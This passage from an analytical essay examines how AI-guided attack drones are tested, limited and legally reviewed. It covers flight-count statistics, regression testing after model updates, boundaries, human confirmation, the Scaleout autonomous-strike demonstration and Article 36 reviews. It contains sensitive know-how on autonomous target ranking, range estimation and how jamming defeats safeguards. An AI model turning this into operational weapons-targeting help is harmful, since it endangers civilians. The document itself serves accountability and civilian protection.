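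Most battlefield footage shows combat and military targets, so a model trained on it has few examples of aid convoys to learn from. Aid convoys can also resemble military ones, because relief organizations often travel in groups, use armored vehicles and keep in constant radio contact. A detector whose labels include "truck" and "minivan" but not "ambulance" will give an ambulance one of its existing labels or fail to detect it.

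A Just Security article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It also calls for commanders to confirm before deployment that testers have checked the system against local aid organizations and civilian conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards for the training data. These proposals mainly concern software that recommends targets to people, but the case for them seems stronger when no person will look at the target before the attack.

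One objection is that an enemy could paint red crosses on its tanks. Just Security acknowledges the risk but replies that misusing an emblem is already illegal, and that one side's crimes don't release the other from its duty to protect civilians. Camera resolution is a more practical obstacle. With the 640-pixel, 60-degree camera from the earlier example, a red cross one meter wide spans about one pixel at 500 meters and between five and six at 100 meters. At that distance, a drone flying at 30 meters a second is a little over three seconds from impact. A better camera would help, as would requiring the drone to fly past and look before attacking, though flying past gives the enemy more time to shoot it down.

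The tests would also need to check whether the model recognizes the emblems themselves or only their color. The Department of Defense gives the example of a car whose vision model learns to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. A model trained on emblems could make the same mistake and spare anything with red paint on it, while missing a faded cross at dusk. Testers would need emblems in bad light, as well as red objects that aren't emblems. If the software passed 20 varied trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Passing also wouldn't protect most civilians, because they carry no emblem.

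### How many flights are enough

If a drone fails on 5% of its flights, its chance of completing n independent flights without a failure is 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 59 flights. So if testers see 59 flights without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce that result less than one time in 20.

For any failure rate p, the number of clean flights needed is

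n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates this is close to 3 divided by p, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed if one fails | No failures, in each of 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |
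| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 59,900 |

The last column applies when the testers want to make the claim separately for each of 20 conditions, such as snow, dusk, forest and city streets. If they instead spread 59 flights over all 20, about three each, and saw no failures, the result would support a claim about the average failure rate, provided the mix of conditions matched the mix in use. It would show almost nothing about any single condition, because three flights in snow without a failure are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 63%.

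The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. NORDA's half hour might have contained 30 dives, if each took a minute. Thirty dives without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above about 10%, but these all involved the same car, driver and light. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on vehicles in general than 30 flights on different days against different vehicles.

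Cost also limits how many test flights are practical. If every trial destroyed a drone that costs $6,000, the price of a Hornet, then 59 flights would cost about $350,000, 2,995 flights about $18 million and 59,900 flights about $360 million. Reusing unarmed drones would cut the cost considerably. A small manufacturer can afford to test for a failure rate below 5%, but even a large state would find it hard to test for one below 0.1% in 20 conditions.

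Whether a given failure rate is good enough depends on how many drones a military launches and how serious the failures are. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. Over that many launches, a failure rate of 5% means about 500 failures, and a rate of one in 1,000 means about ten, or one every nine days. Ten failures would be an excellent result if the drones crashed in fields, but not if they attacked civilians.

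These calculations leave out everything engineers know apart from the flight results. A few dozen clean flights should give more confidence if the drone has also done well on hidden images, on the bench and in simulation, which is why assurance arguments combine different kinds of evidence. But earlier tests add confidence about a particular failure only if they could have revealed it. For example, simulated flights without rain add no confidence about how the drone will perform in rain, however many are run.

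### What an update does to earlier evidence

Each flight without a failure is evidence only for the version of the model that flew it. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free flights starts again at zero for the new version. The Department of Defense points out that training is partly random, so even retraining on the same data can produce a different model.

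In practice, some of the test evidence remains valid after an update to the detector, because the update doesn't affect the motors, the wings or the cooling. Testers can also run the new model on the hidden images in minutes and compare it with the old one. This is a form of regression testing, which checks that whatever worked before still works. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behavior after an update, partly to detect "catastrophic forgetting," in which a network loses one ability while learning another.

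Overall scores are a poor guide to whether an updated model is safer. Suppose the old model mislabels 60 of 3,000 hidden images and the new one mislabels 30, which halves the error rate from 2% to 1%. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old mistakes and introduced 20 new ones. If all 20 are civilian vans at night that it now labels as military trucks, the new model is more dangerous to civilians despite its better score. To notice this, testers have to check which images the two models label differently.

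Testers can replay video from recorded flights to see what a new detector would have marked. But once the new model steers the drone differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen. Tests of the complete drone therefore need new flights or a simulator.

Frequent updates make this testing hard to sustain. A company that issues a new model every two weeks would have to fly more than 200 times a day to make 2,995 flights with each version, or four or five times a day to make 59. The hidden images also become less useful as a test, because developers who hear the score after every update gradually learn what raises it. The US manual calls for the hidden set to grow over time and for testers to support ways of returning to an earlier model if a new one causes trouble.

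The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a partial remedy called task-based certification. Testers first approve a system for a few tasks, such as attacking tanks in open fields by day, and add others as evidence accumulates. This keeps each claim narrow enough to test. But retraining a neural network to recognize one new target can change how it labels all the old ones, so the tasks aren't fully separate.

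Test evidence can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. With an autonomous weapon, the job of proving that a new use works will fall largely to testers. The enemy and the seasons also change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. JSP 936 requires monitoring for this reason, but CSIS found that contracts did not yet reflect the requirement.

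### Ukraine's shorter route

Ukraine can't wait for a years-long test program. One formal step there is codification, which enters a product in the military supply catalog under NATO's system. In June 2025, TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, announced that its guidance module, which takes over when jamming cuts the link, had been codified. According to Kyiv Post, the company said the module could track a stationary target from up to 500 meters away and hit within one meter of it, with the drone flying at up to 120 kilometers an hour. For moving targets, the company gave a range of 150 meters, at speeds of up to 60 kilometers an hour and in winds of up to 10 meters a second.

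These figures are a decent start on a statement of operating conditions, but they leave out light level, weather apart from wind, and clutter around the target. They also come without a number of trials or a failure rate, so a buyer can't tell whether "up to 500 meters" means that the module nearly always works at that distance or that it has worked there once. Codification makes the module easier for the state to identify and buy, but a place in the catalog is not by itself evidence of how often the module fails.

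Most of the learning happens later, in combat. The New York Times called Ukraine "a fast-feedback, live-fire test range," where engineers, investors and front-line units improve weapons together. NORDA's module at first handled only stationary objects, but repeated updates enabled it to chase moving ones. The front is more realistic than any exercise because the jammers, decoys and weather are all real. It also provides more flights than any test range could. Ten thousand flights in three months would be enough to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 if someone recorded how each flight ended.

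The records are the weak point, because a miss is often visible from another drone but a wrong choice of target may not be. If a drone loses its link and destroys a van 50 kilometers behind the front, its operators may never learn who was inside. Units will report the misses and the manufacturer will fix them, but the manufacturer is least likely to learn of the mistakes that are most dangerous to civilians.

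Human Rights Watch welcomes step-by-step improvement but objects to doing it on the battlefield, against real people, as a substitute for finding out beforehand how a system behaves. It also cautions that data from one conflict may be the wrong basis for testing a weapon for another. That matters now because the Pentagon is buying drones based on their record in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Delay also harms people, and a country under attack can reasonably accept risks that another country shouldn't.

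The two positions conflict less over terminal guidance than over self-targeting. When a pilot picks the target, early use at the front mainly risks wasted drones. Software that selects targets could first run on ordinary piloted flights without controlling the drone. It would record which object it would have attacked, and analysts would compare its choice with the pilot's. With thousands of flights a day, Ukraine could collect 3,000 comparisons very quickly without letting the software attack anyone. The method covers only places where the video link works, and pilots make mistakes too, but it would still provide far better evidence about target selection than a record of hits.

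### Better than what?

Even a well-measured failure rate isn't enough to judge whether a weapon is acceptable. Whether one wrong target in 100 flights is good or bad depends partly on what would have happened without the drone.

The natural comparison is with a human pilot. The UK Ministry of Defence lets developers argue that AI carries no more risk than the technology or human decisions it replaces. The Department of Defense also recommends human performance as a baseline, but warns that suitable standards may not exist. For attack drones, the result depends heavily on which pilots are used. According to CSIS's interviewees, ordinary pilots have far lower hit rates than highly skilled ones, so a manufacturer could pass easily by choosing ordinary pilots. A safety comparison would also need the rate at which pilots attack the wrong vehicle, which hit rates don't measure.

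If pilots choose wrongly on 2% of flights and the software on 1%, testers would need about 2,300 flights with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could reduce the number of flights by showing pilots and the software the same recorded approaches, although pilots may decide differently when nothing is at stake.

Jamming complicates the comparison further. Before a Bumblebee hit the warehouse near Borysivka, another pilot had sent two ordinary drones at the same place, and Russian jammers had stopped both. One hit after two failures is suggestive but very weak evidence that the Bumblebee hits more often. A piloted drone that loses its link often crashes before reaching anything, even when its pilot has picked the wrong target. Software that resists jamming therefore completes more of the mistaken attacks as well as more of the correct ones.

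Supporters of autonomous weapons often prefer to compare them with artillery, since a shell can't be stopped after it is fired, even if a bus has just pulled up at the target. The experts who told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI reasoned this way. The US government made a related argument in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service says maintained that automated functions for identifying, tracking and selecting targets can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

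The argument is sound as far as it goes, but whether drones are safer than shells depends on whether one counts harm per weapon, per target destroyed, or in total. Suppose destroying one truck takes either 50 shells, each with a 1% chance of harming a civilian, or two drones, each with a 5% chance. Each drone is five times as dangerous as each shell, but destroying a truck harms civilians only 0.1 times on average with drones, compared with 0.5 times with shells. If drones are so cheap and convenient that the army attacks ten times as many trucks, however, the total harm is 1, twice what it would have been with shells.

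Critics reply that software operating without a person in control may be more prone to mistakes, such as failing to tell civilians from combatants. The New York Times notes that guided missiles and laser-guided bombs, which generals have praised for their precision, have often hit the wrong places and killed innocent people. A precise weapon can still kill the wrong people if its target is misidentified. Some critics would reject any comparison. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the newspaper that letting a machine select targets crosses a moral line, an objection that no failure rate could answer.

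An absolute standard sets a maximum rate of wrongful attacks regardless of the alternative, so a weapon can't pass just because the old one was worse. Human Rights Watch fears that without such a limit, militaries will let the standard of civilian protection slip as they get used to statistical outputs in place of human judgment. The UK ministry also sets a kind of minimum standard by forbidding developers to use AI at all where the problems of assuring it present too much risk. The maximum rate is hard to choose because a limit strict enough to sound responsible may be impossible to test. For a limit of one wrongful attack in a million flights, each model would need about three million test flights without a wrongful attack, which is more than anyone could run.

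Comparing weapons with each other makes sense when a commander is choosing between them for an attack that will happen anyway, but much less sense for the longer-range drones that now hunt trucks on highways far behind the front. Artillery cannot reach many of those roads, and remote pilots cannot keep a link there, so the realistic alternative to the drone is often no attack.

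## What limits the harm when the model is wrong, and who finds out?

People can limit the damage from a mistaken model by restricting where, when and how often a drone may attack. The best check on its choice of target is for a person to look at the target first, but this usually needs a radio link, which jamming can cut. After a strike, whoever launched the drone may never learn that it hit the wrong thing, because the explosion destroys the onboard record.

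### Limits set before launch

Some limits hold however the detector labels an object, while others depend partly on the software. The Red Cross wants international law to require several of these limits.

| Limit | Mistake it contains | Military cost | Does it survive jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded area | Attacks far from the expected targets | Targets that leave the area escape | Yes, if the drone's calculated position is right |
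| Time limit | Attacks after the scene has changed | Less time to search | Yes |
| Narrow target profile | Attacks on objects that the detector correctly labels as something else | Other military targets escape | Yes |
| Cap on attacks | One mistake repeated many times | A slower attack, which warns the enemy | Yes, if people set it before launch |
| Human confirmation | Wrong labels, and civilians near the target | A link and a person's attention | Only if the person confirms before the link fails |
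| Abort or self-neutralization | Attacks by a drone that is lost or unsure | Wasted drones | Yes, but jamming can trigger it |

A time limit on the search helps because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a deserted area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters is about 8% during a ten-minute search and 39% during an hour. But a drone limited to ten minutes will often find no target.

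A narrow target profile gives limited protection against wrong labels. Removing "truck" from the profile doesn't protect a truck that the detector mistakes for a missile launcher. A narrow profile protects civilians much better when the weapon looks for something few of them have. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to Internetua's summary of an article by Amir. It doesn't have to tell a bus from a tank, though airports and ships use radar too. An enemy can often protect a radar by switching it off.

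A one-way drone can attack only once, so a cap on attacks matters mainly for fleets. If every drone in a fleet of 100 would make the same mistake, launching 10 and checking the results before sending the rest limits the wrong choices to 10, provided somebody can see what those drones hit. The person who approves the strikes can also set the cap. In *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, Auterion describes an operator who authorized strikes by three drones, which then flew to three targets on their own.

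Human confirmation is the best protection for a bus that pulls up beside the target. The operator of the FV-014, a German loitering munition, can call off an attack from a ground station if conditions change, according to ASDNews' *Rheinmetall Demos the FV-014 Loitering Munition System* (2026). The designers of any such weapon have to decide what it does when the link fails. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it attacks anyway, the operator can no longer stop it. A satellite link would help at long range, but the Kyiv Independent notes that a Starlink terminal isn't worth mounting on a cheap one-way drone.

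Confirmation can also become a formality. The Lavender tool listed people with apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source who used it said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 600 meters in 20 seconds.

Software can abort an attack when its confidence drops or its position becomes uncertain, but only if it detects the problem. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting AI that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%. A rule to abort below 80% confidence would probably have stopped few of its mistakes.

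False alarms are the main drawback of this limit. Suppose 10 of 100 drones get lost, and the software raises an alarm for 6 of them but also for 15 that are on course. Aborting after every alarm stops 6 lost drones and 15 good attacks, while 4 lost drones fly on. Jamming of satellite signals will tend to cause more alarms, so the limit will stop more good attacks in jammed areas, which is where the military most wants the weapon.

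A drone that aborts its mission still has an explosive on board. Starcopter's training slides for Auterion's planning software show how to set a flight boundary and choose alternate places to land or hover, but a lost drone can't reliably reach those places. It can disarm itself and land, which leaves explosives for someone to find, or blow up in the air, which is safe only over empty ground.

### The Scaleout demonstration

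In January 2026, a small drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems detected several objects on a test range in Sweden, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The strike drew wider attention in September, when Amir reported that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. People also set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button. According to Internetua, a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never intervened.

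Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software used a small YOLO detector on a Jetson Orin Nano to find missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software scored every detected object with a weighted formula and kept updating the ranking, and the drone pursued the highest-ranked one. If the target disappeared from view, the drone flew to its last known position and searched for it there.

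A ranking always puts something first, even if the only objects in the area are three farm vehicles that the detector has mislabeled. To prevent an attack on them, the software needs a minimum score that they don't reach, or people need to draw a boundary that excludes them.

Flying on to the last known position also conflicts with aborting when confidence drops. Continuing makes sense if a launcher has driven behind trees, but less sense if the detector lost the object because it was never a launcher. Scaleout's software stores the time and confidence of the last detection, which it can use to decide whether to continue. The right cutoff depends on how quickly other vehicles might arrive at the same spot.

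The published accounts differ on some details. Scaleout calls the drone the Airolit S1 and doesn't list an engineering vehicle among the target types, while Internetua calls the drone BAE Systems' ALMA. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the listed types, or the accounts may describe different flights. The demonstration is decent evidence that a cheap computer can find, rank and pursue a vehicle in snow and fog. It is much weaker evidence that the limits work, because none of the accounts describes a civilian vehicle entering the area or the drone losing its position. The demonstration also had a standby pilot as a safeguard, which a jammed drone would not have had.

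### Why a line on a map can fail

A boundary stays fixed when people move, so a family that drove into the kill zone near Chasiv Yar would have been in as much danger as a soldier there.

A boundary drawn from outdated intelligence can have civilians inside it. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had prepared the strike's coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Former officials blamed people rather than AI. But a commander who used the same intelligence to draw a drone's attack area would probably have included the school, and the drone could then have attacked a vehicle at the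 school gate without crossing the boundary.

The boundary also fails if the drone's calculated position is wrong. Suppose the drone may attack within a square 2 kilometers on each side, but its calculated position is 300 meters too far west. It will then treat a 300-meter-wide strip beyond the eastern edge as part of the square. That strip covers 0.6 square kilometers, equal to 15% of the permitted area, and may contain a village that the boundary was drawn to exclude.

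Planners can protect against this by keeping attacks at least 300 meters inside every edge. That leaves a square 1.4 kilometers on each side, with only 49% of the original search area. No practical margin would cover an error as large as the D4 drone's 20-minute detour in the rain.

A wrong label can cause a position error of its own. Scaleout's software estimates how far away a target is from its apparent size, using

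distance = f × L / s

where f is a fixed number for the camera, L is the real length of that type of vehicle and s is its length in the image. If the detector labels a 6-meter van as a 12-meter launcher, the calculated distance doubles. A van 150 meters away then seems to be 300 meters away, which could put it on the wrong side of a boundary.

In Scaleout's field tests, estimates from single images were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging them brought the result within 1 to 2 meters of the target's true position. Averaging reduces random errors, but if a wrong label gives the software the wrong length for a van, averaging won't correct the error, because every calculation uses that length. The software could still catch the mistake, because a parked van would appear to move toward the drone as the drone approached.

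Scaleout also lists drift in satellite positioning among its sources of error, which suggests the drone used satellite signals to find its position. If those signals were jammed, the boundary would depend on visual navigation instead.

### Why Ukraine's developers hold back over cities

The Kyiv Independent wrote, apparently in 2025, that there was "no chance" Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so much time over Russian cities and civilians. That was the reporter's judgment, but every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times also said it left the final decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, said the purpose was "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow."

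Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. So the companies currently give up little by keeping a person in charge, and I expect their caution to weaken as the software improves. Matviyuk already considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. Fedorov's account of tests in occupied Crimea, where many civilians live, suggests that the Ukrainian government is willing to go further than these companies.

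An area limit could reduce the danger over cities without ruling out self-targeting. A drone that flies 800 kilometers with a camera covering a strip 500 meters wide passes over 400 square kilometers. If its software can select targets only in a final square 2 kilometers on each side, it can choose from 1% of that area. The military gives up any targets the drone passes on the way. The drone also has to find the right square, and visual navigation is more likely to fail on a long flight.

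### What a one-way drone leaves behind

A piloted drone sends video to the ground, where the pilot's team can save it before the drone explodes. Without a link, the record stays on board. Scaleout's software writes every detection to a small onboard database, with its label, bounding box, confidence and time, and sends the record when a link is available. This works well for a reconnaissance drone that returns, but a one-way drone that stays out of contact until impact destroys its record unless it has already passed a copy to another drone.

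The drone's most useful detections come in the last few seconds, often inside the jammed area, and transmitting can reveal the drone to the enemy. These are bigger obstacles to sending detections than the amount of data. If each detection takes 50 bytes, 200 take 10 kilobytes, which even a link of 10 kilobits a second could carry in eight seconds.

Another drone can film the damage. Analysts can compare the footage with the target if a pilot chose it, but for a self-targeting drone they have only a target profile, so any burning truck may look like a success. A camera that arrives ten minutes later may also miss people who fled or were carried away.

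Wreckage is most informative when a weapon fails to explode, as some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia did. About one in ten of the drones in Jajcay's records was a dud. If that rate holds and investigators can reach a third of the duds, they can examine about 3% of the drones launched. All of these will have malfunctioned, so they may be a poor guide to the drones that worked.

Records kept on the ground can fill part of the gap. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises a history of every model version across a fleet. If the military also saves the boundary and target profile for each flight, investigators can establish what a drone was allowed to attack and run the same model on similar images. They still won't know what the drone's camera recorded before impact.

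These gaps also affect retraining. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). But footage survives mainly when a drone has a working link or returns, so the collection probably includes few final approaches by drones that had lost contact, the conditions in which a self-targeting drone would have to work.

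More footage also doesn't help if the labels are wrong. In the earlier traffic example, 199 of the 294 vehicles that the detector flagged as military were civilian. If developers retrained the model on those images with the detector's own labels, about two-thirds of the new examples would reinforce the same mistake, so someone has to find out what the vehicles actually were.

Scaleout proposes that each ground station retrain the model on its own unit's data and share only the changes to the model. Scaleout's software would combine these changes and send them to every other station, so one battalion's experience of a new camouflage pattern could help the others. Errors from a bad label could spread the same way, although combining changes from many units should dilute them. The images would never leave the unit, which protects military secrets but means an outside investigator would have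 to ask the people who launched the strike to provide them.

### What US investigators have been asking

Even when people choose the targets, a military may not know what part AI played. Airwars, a nonprofit that investigates civilian deaths in war, examined a February 2024 US strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said that software from Project Maven, which marks possible targets in images, had helped identify those targets.

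When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Both statements can be true if the investigation didn't look for AI, but the second makes the first almost worthless as evidence that AI wasn't used.

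Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are mainly meant to judge whether reports of civilian harm are true, so assessors can conclude that a strike killed a civilian without establishing whether a model mislabeled something, and the developers learn nothing they could use to fix the model.

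Simple record-keeping is part of the remedy. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence, according to Airwars. If that notice stayed in the target's file until the strike, investigators would at least know when to ask about the software. For a self-targeting drone, the file would also need to record the model version and the limits set before launch.

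Investigating harm also requires staff. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in early 2026. He also cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Soon afterward, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. If one in 50 of those strikes had led to a credible report of civilian harm, the remaining team member would have had 20 cases from that day alone.

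### What public incident databases can establish

Public databases of AI incidents, which outsiders can consult, mostly repeat press reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI and publishes AI-written summaries of them. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" in Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian officials, people chose the station and the drone hit a wall nearby, so a reader of the summary would blame the software for a decision that people made.

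The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* calls the Chasiv Yar test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. But the twenty articles about the test repeat one drone maker's unconfirmed account, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

The number of entries can mislead too, because the monitor covers possible harms as well as actual ones. OECD's *Greece and US Firms Develop Armed Autonomous Drones with AI Targeting* (2026) describes a partnership to arm the V-BAT reconnaissance drone. It may be a useful warning, but it reports no harm that has already happened, so it isn't evidence that a weapon failed.

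These databases are useful for finding reports and checking when a claim first appeared, and the AI Incident Database also keeps copies of articles that might otherwise disappear. But neither can provide a failure rate, which depends on the number of launches. Five known wrongful attacks would mean a rate of at least 5% if a military had launched 100 drones, but at least 0.05% if it had launched 10,000. Attacks in a city with reporters are also far more likely to be recorded than attacks on a road behind the front. The military could supply the number of launches and the limits on each flight, but it often has good reasons to keep both secret.

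## What does a legal weapons review ask, and can it judge a trained model?

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon or method of warfare. The reviewers ask whether the weapon's or method's normal use would break international law and, if so, whether conditions on its use would solve the problem. They can judge a weapon that runs a trained model, but their judgment applies only to the tested version, targets and conditions. It also depends on data that the developer usually holds. A review does very little to restrain a government that wants to attack civilians.

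### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

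The duty to review a weapon applies in peacetime and starts early. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), an exploratory study needs only a light review, but development needs a more intensive one. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion or another government's. Even if American lawyers had approved the Hornet, Ukraine would still have to review it.

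The review covers more than the explosive. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor together with the missile it belongs to. By the same reasoning, the detector on an attack drone is part of the weapon. Buchan doesn't count software that helps a military aircraft navigate as part of the weapon, but a one-way drone's navigation software guides the explosive to its target, so a reviewer should include it. A "means" of warfare is non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender in this group, and Ukraine's Avengers would probably belong there too. Buchan's examples of a "method" of warfare include attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones.

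More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not, so Article 36 binds them only if it is also customary law. Customary rules arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The large number of parties supports customary status, as does the duty to review weapons in a declaration signed in St. Petersburg in 1868. But few parties seem to carry out reviews. The practice of states outside the protocol is stronger evidence, since parties may be acting only because they signed. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to review weapons, and neither says that customary law requires it to.

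The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also derives a duty to review from the Geneva Conventions, which require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. Buchan agrees that this obliges a state to review a weapon before fielding it. He considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it starts later and covers only the law of war.

The United States reviews weapons under Department of Defense policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Reviews are still useful to it because customary law forbids indiscriminate weapons whether or not a state has joined the protocol, and it is better to find a problem before buying 10,000 drones than afterward. Israel gave a similar reason in 2016, calling reviews the "best instrument" for making sure that it uses only lawful means of warfare. Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare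 more generally, but American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate targeting tool might escape review.

### The questions in order

The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure, but most reviews seem to follow similar steps. Reviewers begin by describing the weapon and its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can murder a prisoner with a lawful rifle. For an attack drone, the description should include the model version, the labels it can assign, the target profile, the kind of area where the drone will operate, and each operating mode. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in Articles of War's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that a reviewer should be able to identify where a human exercises judgment in each mode. The Bumblebee can fly with or without a pilot, so approving one mode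 shouldn't count as approving the other.

Next, the reviewers look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but none bans autonomous weapons as a class. The closest precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off.

If no specific ban applies, two general prohibitions remain. The first covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which mostly concerns what the explosive does to a human body, so the software hardly matters. The second, where the software matters a great deal, covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, writes in *Autonomous Lethal Drones* (2026)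 that a weapon must have at least a reasonable probability of affecting its intended target, and that this depends on the conditions as well as the technology.

For a self-targeting drone, those conditions include the traffic where it will be used. Reviewers could reasonably approve a drone with the detector from the earlier traffic example for use on an abandoned track at the front, but reject it for use on a highway, where most of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. A review that describes the normal use only as "attacking military vehicles" omits the traffic, which is the most important fact.

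Article 36 also requires states to check a weapon against their other obligations, such as those under human rights and environmental law. Lawyers disagree about the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience." Some treat it as a separate rule that every new weapon must satisfy, which would severely restrict weapons that select people as targets. Buchan considers it only an aid to interpreting other rules, because he finds that state practice doesn't support the stricter reading.

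In the last step, the reviewer attaches conditions to the approval. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist to prevent its use in the second situation.

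Test results can show where to draw such a line. Suppose a drone makes 299 daylight flights without choosing a wrong target, which supports a claim that its error rate by day is below 1%. At dusk it makes 20 flights and chooses a wrong target on two. Its true error rate at dusk could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A sensible reviewer would approve the drone for daylight and ask for more flights at dusk. But the restriction won't protect anyone if it stays in a classified file, so it would be safer to have the planning software block any attack that ends after sunset.

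### Few known reviews, and little published

Buchan cites a figure of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct weapons reviews in 2019. Even if all of them were parties to the protocol, they would make up less than 12% of its members. More states may conduct reviews, since they usually keep them secret. A later meeting of experts in Sydney doesn't suggest much change. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that people from eight states attended, and conclude that conducting reviews is still "far from universal."

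States have good reasons to keep reviews secret, because a review may list the weapon's weaknesses. But this means outsiders can't tell whether a review was thorough or just a signature on a form. States have been more willing to share their procedures. Australia has published its guide for reviewers, and in 2022 six states, including the United States and Britain, proposed a set of good practices. This is progress since 2020, when Sanders and Copeland complained in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there were no standard methods. But a published procedure still doesn't show what a state decided about any particular drone.

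### Test results as legal evidence

Reviewers have always used technical evidence, such as ballistics data and studies of wounds. With most older weapons, engineers can also explain why the results should hold. They know why a shell lands where it does and can calculate how a stronger wind would change its path. Nobody can give a similar explanation of why a detector labeled one van a truck and the next one a car. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement."

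A model's good test record could be luck if it consists of a few hundred similar images. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation once the model has done well on thousands of varied images that its developers never saw. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because large trials have shown what the drugs do. But test data supports approval only for conditions like those in the test.

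Buchan would require technical experts to convince the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewers could restrict it to stable environments, require direct human control throughout or reject it. This cautious rule's demand for explanations would count against practically every trained detector, including very reliable ones, and jamming cuts off direct human control. I think predictability in the expected conditions is a better test, with explanations as extra evidence where engineers can provide them.

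The law sets no acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. If a drone chooses the wrong target on 1% of its flights, one lawyer might consider it discriminate enough and another might not. More test flights would give a more precise estimate of that rate but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### When the weapon does part of the attacker's job

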